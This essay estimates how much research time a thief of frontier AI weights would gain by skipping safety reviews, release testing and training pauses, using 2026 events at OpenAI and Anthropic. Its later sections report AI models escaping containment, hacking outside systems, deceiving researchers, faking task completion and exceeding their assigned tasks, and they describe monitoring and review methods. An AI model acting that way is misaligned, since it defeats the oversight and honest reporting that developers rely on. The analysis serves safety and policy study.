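# How much speed a thief of a frontier AI model gains by skipping safety work

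## What a thief could skip, and how to count the time saved

Training a frontier AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model or train it further. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend time, computing power and staff on safety each time they build a new model. They test the model for dangerous abilities, train it to behave as intended, review it before their own employees may use it, and release it to the public in stages. A rival that copied the weights could skip all safety work and put the savings into research. How much sooner would it then have the next model?

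The time a thief saves by skipping safety work depends at least as much on when that work happens in the development sequence as on how much of it there is. A month of testing can delay a developer by a month, or not at all if it runs alongside other work that takes at least as long.

### One model generation, in order

A model generation runs from the start of work on a new frontier model to the point where that model can help build its successor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, describes development in several stages. These often overlap, so the list below follows roughly the order in which they begin.

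In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and other data. This stage involves little safety work apart from some filtering of the data. The thief does not have to repeat it for the stolen model, but would have to do it if the successor needs a new pretraining run.

Post-training comes next. It now consists largely of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. A lot of safety work happens at this stage. Developers add alignment training (training meant to make the model act as they intend), monitor what the model does while it practises, and isolate the computers it runs on. Sometimes they pause training altogether. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning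 on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff start using the model for real work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a safety review of both the model and its safeguards comes between one phase and the next. Before employees may use a model outside its sealed research environment, OpenAI tests how well it behaves and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing, in part by replaying records of earlier coding work. After the review, the model can reach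 the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its existing evaluations had not caught, and later restored limited access.

Developers evaluate and review the model further before releasing it to the public. 日本時事新聞 lists a wider set of alignment and safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards and, for the most capable models, outside testers. The last step is staged deployment, in which developers release the model to a few users first and to more as evidence of safety builds up. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models first to select partners.

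### The research loop, the release path and the critical path

Once staff begin to use the model, the work splits into two chains, the research loop and the release path. The research loop is the developer's internal cycle of training a model, using it for research and training the next one. The release path is the set of steps between finishing a model and making it available to outside users. Public release isn't part of the research loop, so a delay on the release path has little effect on when the next model is ready.

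Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, available internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). A thief that stole the file on 24 February and skipped every later test would have gained six weeks towards a public launch, which it may not want. It would have gained nothing towards the next model apart from whatever chips and staff the tests tied up, because Anthropic's staff could already work with the early version during those six weeks.

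Models help build their successors. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". For this reason, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines an internally deployed model by the privileged jobs it does, such as AI research and generating training data, whether or not the public can also use it. That definition is the useful one for a question about speed. The chains of internal and public models may also diverge further. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected the labs to keep research-capable models internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment.

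(Release does feed back into research eventually, since customers pay for chips. But that effect is slow, and a thief working in secret has no customers for the stolen model anyway.)

How much safety work falls inside the research loop depends partly on how dangerous the developer thinks the model is. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company began rewriting in 2026, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, which mostly delays release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it, and these slow research. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. A thief therefore probably saves more time if it steals a more capable model, because more of the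 victim's precautions then delay work on the next model.

Even inside the research loop, a task adds calendar time only if other work has to wait for it. Project planners use the term "critical path" for the chain of steps in which any delay holds up the whole project. Suppose, with invented dates, that a four-week training job on a full cluster of chips starts on 1 March 2027, and a two-week safety test of an earlier version of the model starts the same day. The test ends on 14 March and the training job on 28 March. A thief that skips the test still finishes on 28 March, so it saves no time.

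Small changes to the arrangement give quite different savings:

| Arrangement | Finish with the test | Finish without it | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week test runs beside the training job | 28 March | 28 March | 0 |
| The same, but the test takes a tenth of the cluster | 30 March | 28 March | 1.4 |
| The job may start only once the test is over | 11 April | 28 March | 14 |
| Six-week test runs beside the job, and staff may not use the new model until it ends | 11 April | 28 March | 14 |

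In the last case, the developer does six weeks of testing but the thief saves only two, because the other four ran while the cluster was busy anyway. Adding up the lengths of published safety tests therefore overstates the time saved, perhaps by a lot. Assuming that work done in parallel adds no time understates it, because a test that borrows chips from the training job slows that job a little.

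### Three kinds of alignment tax

When safety work borrows chips, it takes up computing power directly and any delay follows from that, so it helps to count computing power and time separately. The total burden is usually called the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, by markovial, defines it as the extra money, developer time and computing power used, and the performance lost, in making sure a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, split the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

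A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline. Leike suggested expressing it as the percentage of extra computing power the aligned model needs, when it is run, to match the baseline's score. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to do so, the tax is 100 percent. Comparing the same model's scores before and after alignment training measures this kind of tax. The result can be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises scores, and in that case a thief that skips it ends up with a lower-scoring model.

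A development tax is the effort and expense of safety work itself: researchers' time, computing power, and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. The relevant figures are the shares of a developer's chips and staff that go to alignment and monitoring. (Leike roughly guessed that the tax for InstructGPT, an early aligned model, was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost.) A thief can turn part of this tax into saved time by moving the freed chips and people to training.

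A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to get from a pretrained model to a sufficiently aligned one. Leike listed the steps, from collecting prompts through several rounds of training to human evaluation. They ran one after another, so a delay in any of them delayed the rest. The evidence for this tax is the dates when a run paused, when staff got access, and when the public did. Leike counts the time until deployment, but for the thief the count has to stop earlier, on the day the model can start work on its successor. Any days after that belong to the release path.

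Whether a few days matter depends on the kind of race. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date, and imagines a system that improves itself so quickly that whoever gets there first wins control. In that scenario, a project would lose if its system took 100 days longer to build, even if the system were twice as capable and half the price. The same 100 days would hardly matter in a slow economic contest.

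### What the thief has and what it lacks

For this estimate, the thief is an organisation that already trains large models. It has competent staff and some computing power, though quite possibly less than the victim. It gets a complete copy of the weights on the day the victim's own staff begin to use the model, but nothing else from the victim.

That last condition matters because the weights contain little of the method the victim used to produce them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, points out that a thief with a stolen weight file can immediately run the model and adapt it without any research of its own. The techniques it would need to build the next model are in code, internal documents, conversations and people's heads. The weight file also lacks the training data. Banerjee, in *Why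 Steal Model Weights?*, takes much the same view, that the weights reveal the model's architecture "but not much else".

This assumption does not fully hold. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, and Banerjee adds that anyone who prompts a model trained on its developer's internal documents might be able to extract trade secrets. Banerjee also suspects that an attacker able to take the weights has already taken many of the secrets. That seems right, so a real thief may well be faster than the one assumed here. But stolen code would speed up a thief who does safety work as much as one who skips it, so counting that gain as time saved by skipping safety work would make the estimate too high.

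Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model if it speeds up AI research, and gives the hypothetical example of one that makes research five times as fast. A thief would get that benefit even if it ran every safety test its victim does.

### Days saved, speed ratios and leads

Discussions of this question switch between three quantities: days saved per generation, the ratio of the two developers' speeds, and the change in the lead (the time between one developer's best model and a rival's equally capable one). *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), for example, puts the Chinese frontier about six months behind the American one before a theft of weights, and elsewhere measures progress by how many times a model multiplies the speed of research. Both units are reasonable, but the first measures a lead and the second measures speed.

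Suppose the victim needs 120 days for one turn of the research loop, and 12 of those days are safety delays on the critical path. A thief with equal resources needs 108. It saves 12 days per generation, it is about 1.11 times as fast, and if both start level it is 12 days ahead after one generation and 36 after three. Now give the thief fewer chips, so that the same work without the safety steps takes it 150 days. Skipping safety still saves it 12 days, since it would otherwise have needed 162. But its speed is 0.8 of the victim's, and it falls another 30 days behind with every generation. "The thief saves 12 days" is true in both cases. (The full sum also has to subtract what the thief loses by going without the safety work.)

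A ratio of speeds does not convert directly into months either. In the mathematical model of the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), slower research delays a given capability by less than in proportion. Growth in computing power alone is enough to produce this effect. If a developer's research capacity doubles every year, a project that takes 12 months at full speed takes about 19 months at half speed, rather than 24, because more of the work falls in the later months, when the developer has more chips.

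The lead is what matters strategically. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another model of competing developers, a lead buys time to respond because a follower must first erase it. Stealing the newest weights immediately erases most of a lead, whatever the thief does about safety afterwards. The days the thief saves by skipping safety work change the lead only gradually, with each generation of models. Outsiders may not see this happening. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a lag between what a company has internally and what its rivals can observe, and finds that a longer lag lets the company build a larger lead before anyone can respond. A thief that never releases a model could prolong that lag for as long as it kept the model secret.

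## Delay before public release: evaluations, outside testers and staged access

The wait before public release is the easiest delay from safety work to measure from outside, because developers announce their launches and journalists report when one is delayed. In 2026 these waits ran from a few days to about six weeks, and OpenAI dropped one launch altogether. However, most of this time holds up the release and not the developer's research.

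### From six months of testing to a few days

The usual baseline is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 after about six months of testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving testers only days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarizes that report, identifies o3 as the model being tested this quickly. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers had less than a week in some cases. The word "reckless" came from a current tester, who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

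Safety testing delayed GPT-4's launch by at most six months, and probably by less, since OpenAI was presumably also turning the model into a product during that time.

Testing time later fell partly because the tests were done differently. The Decoder describes tests on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in development. Because these tests run while development continues, they add little delay before release. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI also pointed to automated testing, which does the same work in less time.

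Part of the reduction in testing time came from skipping tests. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had run its most demanding checks for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, only on older and weaker models. These checks require custom datasets, extra training of the model and outside experts, but a thief saves no time by skipping them if the developer already does.

By July 2026, outside testers across the industry were short of time. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, says in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* that independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before launch and now have as little as five days. That is one person's estimate, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports the same complaint from other testers, some of whom now get days instead of weeks. Skipping outside testing would once have saved a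 thief up to 35 days on the way to a public launch, but might now save five.

Skipping outside tests also frees few resources. According to Axios, testers often share a single connection to the model with capped usage, which hurts the tests but means they use little of the developer's computing power. The tests also cost money. Canal said that a harder cybersecurity benchmark would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty of them would cost at most $2 million, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models.

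### Launch delays in 2026

While routine testing windows shrank, Anthropic and OpenAI held back some of their strongest models for weeks because of what those models could do.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 42 days after its staff first used the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the testing done in that time. Without human help, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them. Anthropic also tested it for help with chemical and biological weapons, for its ability to work autonomously and for signs of misalignment, and gave it to outside testers, including government organisations. The company then offered it only to selected partners that maintain important software, for defensive work. Anthropic's scaling policy, its published rules for managing the risks of powerful models,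 did not require this restriction.

Safety accounts for only part of the 42 days. Staff received an early version on 24 February, but most of the evaluations in the system card used the final version, so Anthropic was still training the model for some of that time. It also had to make arrangements with partners. After 7 April, however, only safety concerns kept the model from general release.

The public got a model of similar strength on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. This new model came in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them. Fable 5, the public form, has added classifiers, programs that check for requests in dangerous fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners. Before launching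 Fable 5, Anthropic had to build the classifiers and have testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, try to break them.

When OpenAI reported its finding about GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities on 7 August, it said it would slow development and expand testing before any release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company had also told the White House about the delay. OpenAI released the model 27 days later, on 3 September. It went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

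OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the extra work. The company trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, had people and other models attack its safeguards, and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set very hard hacking tasks and, as bait, left the surrounding security systems open to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, attacked those systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. These figures compare two models, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the extra weeks.

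The 27 days from the announcement to the launch are only a rough measure of the delay, because outsiders did not know when OpenAI had originally meant to launch. If it had planned to launch in late August, the delay was about a week.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a launch that failed on safety grounds. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, but in internal testing it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in late September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*).

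NPR called this a delay, Gangwar called it a cancellation, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. Later events fit a cancellation better. The next Astra model was GPT-6.2, which OpenAI presented as its new frontier model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates the launch to 17 November and names GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1, as the predecessor. Customers would have had a better model sometime in October, so they waited 17 to 47 days longer for one.

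### Delay imposed by government

Since June 2026, the US government has been able to add to the delay before public release. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank. Compliance is voluntary, and the legal site Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made it compulsory without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

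Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used another means, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. The withdrawal began three days after Fable 5, one of the two models, went on sale and lasted 19 days, until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, while Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, wrote that the administration had made Anthropic pull both models from the market.

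OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first give its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default".

The order states a maximum of 30 days for this voluntary process, but the actual wait could be shorter or longer. The administration reportedly finished its framework for pre-release access in early August but did not publish it, and companies still did not know how long a review would take when Axios covered the briefings that month. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only".

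A government review can also run alongside the developer's own tests. If outside testers have a model for five weeks, a 30-day review that starts on the same day adds no delay, but if they have it for only five days, the same review adds up to 25 days. A government review can therefore cause the longest delays for developers that have cut their own testing the most.

The intervals so far compare as follows:

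| Model | Interval | Days | What ran in the interval | Part due to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Before its release in 2023 | About 180 | Testing, presumably beside product work | At most 180 days |
| o3 | Before its release in 2025 | Under 7 for some testers | Shortened and partly automated tests | A few days |
| Outside testers' window, several developers | As of July 2026 | As few as 5, once about 35 | Independent tests before launch | At most the window itself |
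| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February to 7 April 2026 | 42 | Further training, evaluations, outside tests, arrangements with partners | Somewhere below 42 days |
| Anthropic's two top models | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | 19 | Withdrawal on government orders | All of it, on the government's account |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August to 3 September 2026 | 27 | New safeguards, attacks on them, monitoring | Probably most of the delay, which was at most about 27 days |
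| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October launch to GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026 | 17 to 47 | Work on a replacement | All of it |

### What a thief gains by skipping the wait

Skipping the delay before public release could save a thief much of that time if it wanted to sell the stolen model, but hardly any if it wanted to build the next one, because the victim's researchers usually have a model long before customers do.

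Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic's staff used it throughout the 42 days, and the company drew on staff reports and automated monitoring of that use for its safety findings. Anthropic also considered whether the model was speeding up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It concluded that this wasn't happening, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The question only arises for a model already at work inside the company. For Mythos 5, Anthropic published examples of such work, including a piece of research on steering a model's behaviour and a more robust evaluation system that the model built from a single prompt.

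A thief with the same file could have put it to the same uses at most 24 hours before Anthropic's own staff, because the company spent that long on a review before giving them access.

The Astra delay is more mixed, since OpenAI slowed development as well as release. The company's account of the risks helps to separate the two delays. OpenAI was guarding against people who might use Astra to attack others and against Astra taking unauthorised actions. It noted that the second risk also exists during internal development.

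Most protections against hostile users matter only once the model has outside users. These include refusal training, stricter treatment of suspicious accounts and gradual expansion of access to hacking features. A thief that keeps the model to itself can skip these measures, but OpenAI's researchers didn't have to wait for them either. Isolated training environments and monitoring of internal use, however, can delay research directly.

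OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, six days before it released the current one. Because the hold on that run ended before the hold on the launch, the 27 days in the table don't measure the time lost to research.

Some of the work served both public release and internal research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company based its new monitoring of outside use on the system it already ran internally. An estimate that included all the work of building a monitor in both the release path and the research loop would count that work twice.

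A thief's advantage from stealing GPT-6.1 Astra would depend on whether OpenAI's own researchers could still use the model after the company dropped the launch. If they kept using it, the decision did not slow their research. If they lost access too, a thief with a copy would have had a research tool that OpenAI had given up. But the model deceives its users and exceeds its instructions, so the thief would lose some of that gain to bad work.

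Government access before release gives a thief no research time over the developer, as long as the developer's staff can use the model in the meantime. The same is true of the 19 days in June if Anthropic could still use its models internally. An export rule that also barred the developer's foreign employees from using the model would give a thief research time, because it would take the model away from people who do the research.

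A rival that stole Fable 5's weights could use the model's full strength for frontier AI development, which a rival that waited for the public release could not. Fable 5's classifiers detect requests for such work, including building pretraining software, and the system sends them to a weaker model. The classifiers are separate from the weights, so a thief could run the model without them. This advantage comes from the theft itself, not from skipping safety work.

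All this could change if developers moved their tests earlier. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He argued that a capable misaligned model would already do damage during training or internal tests. Shortly before he wrote this, in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models had broken out of a walled-off test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

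If outside testers got access during training, their five days or five weeks of testing could fall inside the research loop. Whether that slowed the next model would depend on whether training had to stop for them. Earlier access might make the developer safer, but it would also give a thief more testing to skip. The evidence from 2026 that release testing takes little of the victim's research time therefore applies to tests as developers schedule them now.

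### What a late release costs the victim

A late release still sends some of the developer's customers' money elsewhere. RANE makes this argument about government limits on releases, warning that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models.

In an invented example, a new model raises its developer's revenue by 20 percent from the day it launches. If the launch comes 42 days late, the developer loses 20 percent of 42 days' revenue, or a little over eight days' worth. If it pays for all its research out of revenue, it also loses about eight days of research spending. It probably loses far less than eight days of progress, though, because its present staff and chips keep working, any chips it can't afford would have arrived months later, and investors may well cover the gap.

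Users give developers information as well as money. OpenAI tests new models on difficult conversations taken from its products, many of which existing models handled badly. It does the same with harmful requests to models that can act through connected software. Internal testing is unlikely to cover everything that a large number of users try.

But these examples came from earlier models, which stay on sale while a new one waits, so data keeps coming in during a six-week delay. The delay postpones only what users would reveal about the new model, and internal use fills some of that gap. In one simulation, OpenAI tested Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experience of using Astra internally also shaped the safeguards for the public version. Staged access helps too, since partners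 can report problems before everyone else has the model.

The lessons a developer learns in the first days after a launch may also concern safeguards more than research. Anthropic changed the behaviour of Fable 5's classifier for AI development within two days of launch. The change mattered to customers but probably did little to advance the next model.

The indirect effect of delaying release should therefore add only a little time to the estimate, perhaps a few days for a six-week delay, and it appears one or more model generations later. It slows the victim but saves the thief no time, because the thief gets no user data while it works in secret.

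### Reading a release gap as a research delay

The gap between a finished model and its launch is not the time that safety takes out of research, though analysts may treat it that way because release dates are public and internal dates often are not. In the earlier example, one turn of the victim's research loop took 120 days. An analyst who subtracted Mythos Preview's 42-day gap would wrongly conclude that a thief with equal resources needs only 78 days per turn, making the thief 1.54 times as fast and 126 days ahead after three generations.

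Staff were already using the model during those 42 days, so those days are not part of the 120. Only the 24-hour review had to finish before staff could use the model. Subtracting that day leaves 119, which makes the thief less than 1 percent faster and puts it three days ahead after three generations. Both estimates use the same public dates, but the time saved per generation differs by a factor of 42.

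The time between two launches can mislead in the same way. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days apart. If OpenAI had launched GPT-6.1 on 1 October, GPT-6.2 Astra would have followed 28 days later. The company would have looked more than twice as fast from outside, even if its researchers had worked with the same models on the same days.

A short gap between internal use and public release can also hide a real delay. Suppose a developer keeps a new model from its own staff for two weeks of safety checks, then gives it to staff and customers on the same day. The gap is zero, but the developer's research has lost up to two weeks. A thief that took the file at the start of those checks would gain the full two weeks. The date that matters for research speed is when the developer's own staff could start using the model.

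## Delay inside the research loop: internal reviews and training pauses

Before 2026, Anthropic let its staff use a new model as soon as tests run during training suggested that a version was ready. In February 2026, it added a check that a model has to pass before work with it can continue. Later that year, OpenAI went much further and twice stopped training its most capable models. These delays affect the next model as well as the public launch of the current one, so a thief who skipped them would gain research time. The gain could be one day or more than a month per model generation, depending mainly on whether OpenAI's pauses were one-off repairs.

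### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Claude Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic worried about what a misaligned version might do inside the company's own systems. For 24 hours, it let only a small testing group use the model as an agent, with tools to carry out tasks by itself. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They ran automated audits of the model's behaviour, once normally and once while suppressing its awareness of being tested. They also checked whether it was hiding dangerous abilities and replayed a week of real requests staff had made to coding agents. Security staff tried to get it to steal company secrets. The team then combined the results into one recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before staff got access on 24 February.

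The review was short because the assessments ran in parallel. A dozen one-day assessments would have taken 12 days if run one after another. The review also restricted only the use of the model, an early version that Anthropic later improved with further training.

The reviewers found no evidence that the model had consistent goals that conflicted with Anthropic's, and they recommended going ahead. They did see early signs of some problems, such as the model sometimes claiming to have completed steps that it had made up. Anthropic says the review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions.

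Anthropic gives several reasons for the miss. Its automated auditor is poor at imitating very long working sessions, which were the main concern. A small testing group also can't produce the variety of tasks that a whole company does, and the 24-hour limit led testers to focus on the most blatant failures. Anthropic calls the exercise a coarse check, but thinks it was worth doing and will repeat it for future models.

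### What a longer review might cost

More time would have helped only partly, because some of the worst behaviour was very rare. When Anthropic monitored internal use, it found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions.

Testers need about 30,000 responses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in 10,000 responses, and about 3 million sessions for one that occurs once in a million sessions. Anthropic's whole alignment assessment of the model, which continued long after the 24 hours, produced tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts. A longer review might therefore have caught the more common problem but would probably have missed the rarer one, unless testers found situations that provoked it.

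Some improvements to the review need no extra time. For example, Anthropic wants to rehearse it on an even earlier version of the model, to fix broken tests before the 24 hours begin. Very long tasks are harder to speed up, because reviewers can't observe three days of a model's work in a one-day review.

Suppose the review took a week. Staff would still have the previous model, so the developer would lose less than a week of research. If the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one does, the developer loses *N* × (1 − 1/*r*) days of work at the new speed during an *N*-day review. In a seven-day review, it loses about 0.6 days if the new model makes research 10 percent faster, and 5.6 days if the model makes research five times as fast, as in Banerjee's hypothetical example. It loses the full seven days only if the next step can't begin without the new model, for instance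 because that model has to generate the training data.

### Four interruptions at OpenAI

OpenAI's interruptions in 2026 lasted longer than Anthropic's review, but each stopped a different part of the company's work.

The earliest delay affected only limited internal use of one model, which OpenAI had trained to work by itself for long periods. The model was unusually persistent and sometimes exceeded its permitted limits when it met an obstacle. OpenAI withdrew access and built new evaluations from these failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

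OpenAI described all this on 20 July but did not say how long the pause had lasted. It said that it had announced a mathematical result by the model about two months earlier and had restored access several weeks before 20 July. If the whole pause fell between the announcement of that result and the return of access, it lasted six weeks at most. The pause probably delayed research very little, since few people had access to the model before it and everyone could still use other models.

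A broader interruption followed the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored code execution in a more restricted form fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Axios reported that OpenAI staff at a security conference in early August were still saying the company had slowed its testing while it improved security.

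Many jobs waited longer than two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that a significant number were still on hold in mid-August, until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so work aimed purely at making models more capable, which a thief would most want to speed up, had to wait longer.

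Accounts differ on how much work OpenAI paused. On 18 August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused some aspects of training while other research and product work continued. Two weeks later, a company spokesperson explaining Astra's late release told Fortune (2026) that "everything was paused". The first account is more believable because it matches OpenAI's own detailed description.

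The third interruption, a hold on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, lasted until 28 August. It seems to have begun with the two-week pause in July. If so, it lasted between 28 days (from 31 July) and 58 days (from 1 July) and included the pause, so adding the two would count those two weeks twice. OpenAI says smaller training jobs continued under stricter controls during the hold. It was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September.

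Less than a month after the large run restarted, OpenAI paused training again. On 20 September, a research model reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to keep it offline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that its fixes worked and doing more adversarial testing.

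By OpenAI's dates, this pause lasted 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that outsiders learned of it only on 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI had disclosed other incidents. Counting from the announcement would give six days.

Most work could continue from where it had stopped, but OpenAI chose not to resume training the model that had reached the internet. Instead, it planned a new run with further alignment improvements. Starting over could cause a longer delay than the pause did. For example, if the abandoned run had already been going for two weeks, repeating it would add two weeks to the 11-day pause. But this was an internal research model, and the next frontier model may not have depended on it.

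OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It has some reason to emphasise the cost, since a costly pause looks more responsible. It has also used the cost to argue for common rules. In a December proposal, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. Still, holding the largest run for at least four weeks must have been expensive.

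### Why Anthropic did not pause

Anthropic had no comparable pause that summer. In mid-August it said its most capable models would not require one as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. According to Axios, the company argues that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

Anthropic has also argued that the world becomes less safe if one developer stops while its rivals race ahead. It gave this reason in February 2026 for withdrawing an earlier pledge to pause in similar circumstances, according to TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. A company that believes this would have a reason to keep going even if its safeguards were weak, so the absence of a pause is not strong evidence that Anthropic's safeguards were good enough.

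Anthropic's record is mixed. Its models also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after the company accidentally left the models connected to the internet. It responded to incidents with Mythos Preview by changing the training several times while staff kept using the model. Such changes take effort and computing power but add few days of delay.

OpenAI's pause may have set the company back less than the number of days suggests. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. If that is right, carrying on would have slowed OpenAI down too, though a thief with a different workforce might not lose researchers this way.

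The estimate depends more on the difference between the two companies than on which of them was right. A thief that copied Anthropic's model in 2026 had a one-day review and no training pauses to skip, while one that copied OpenAI's could skip several weeks of stopped or slowed training. This could change, because by late September the heads of both companies were calling for slower development.

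### Repairs and recurring gates

A one-off repair delays only one generation of models, unlike a gate that every generation must pass. Much of OpenAI's work during its pauses was repair, such as separating risky jobs from one another and from the internet, and removing shared services that an attacker could exploit. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes offline training environments and a large effort in which the company's strongest models attacked the barriers. OpenAI won't have to build these defences from scratch for its next model.

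Each repair may happen only once, but more capable models can expose new weaknesses, so repairs may keep coming. The September pause came less than four weeks after OpenAI had restarted its large run under stricter security requirements. Condon wrote that the company told reporters it expects to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge. The length of these repairs is also hard to predict. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to reach a reasonable standard of safety, not imposing a fixed delay.

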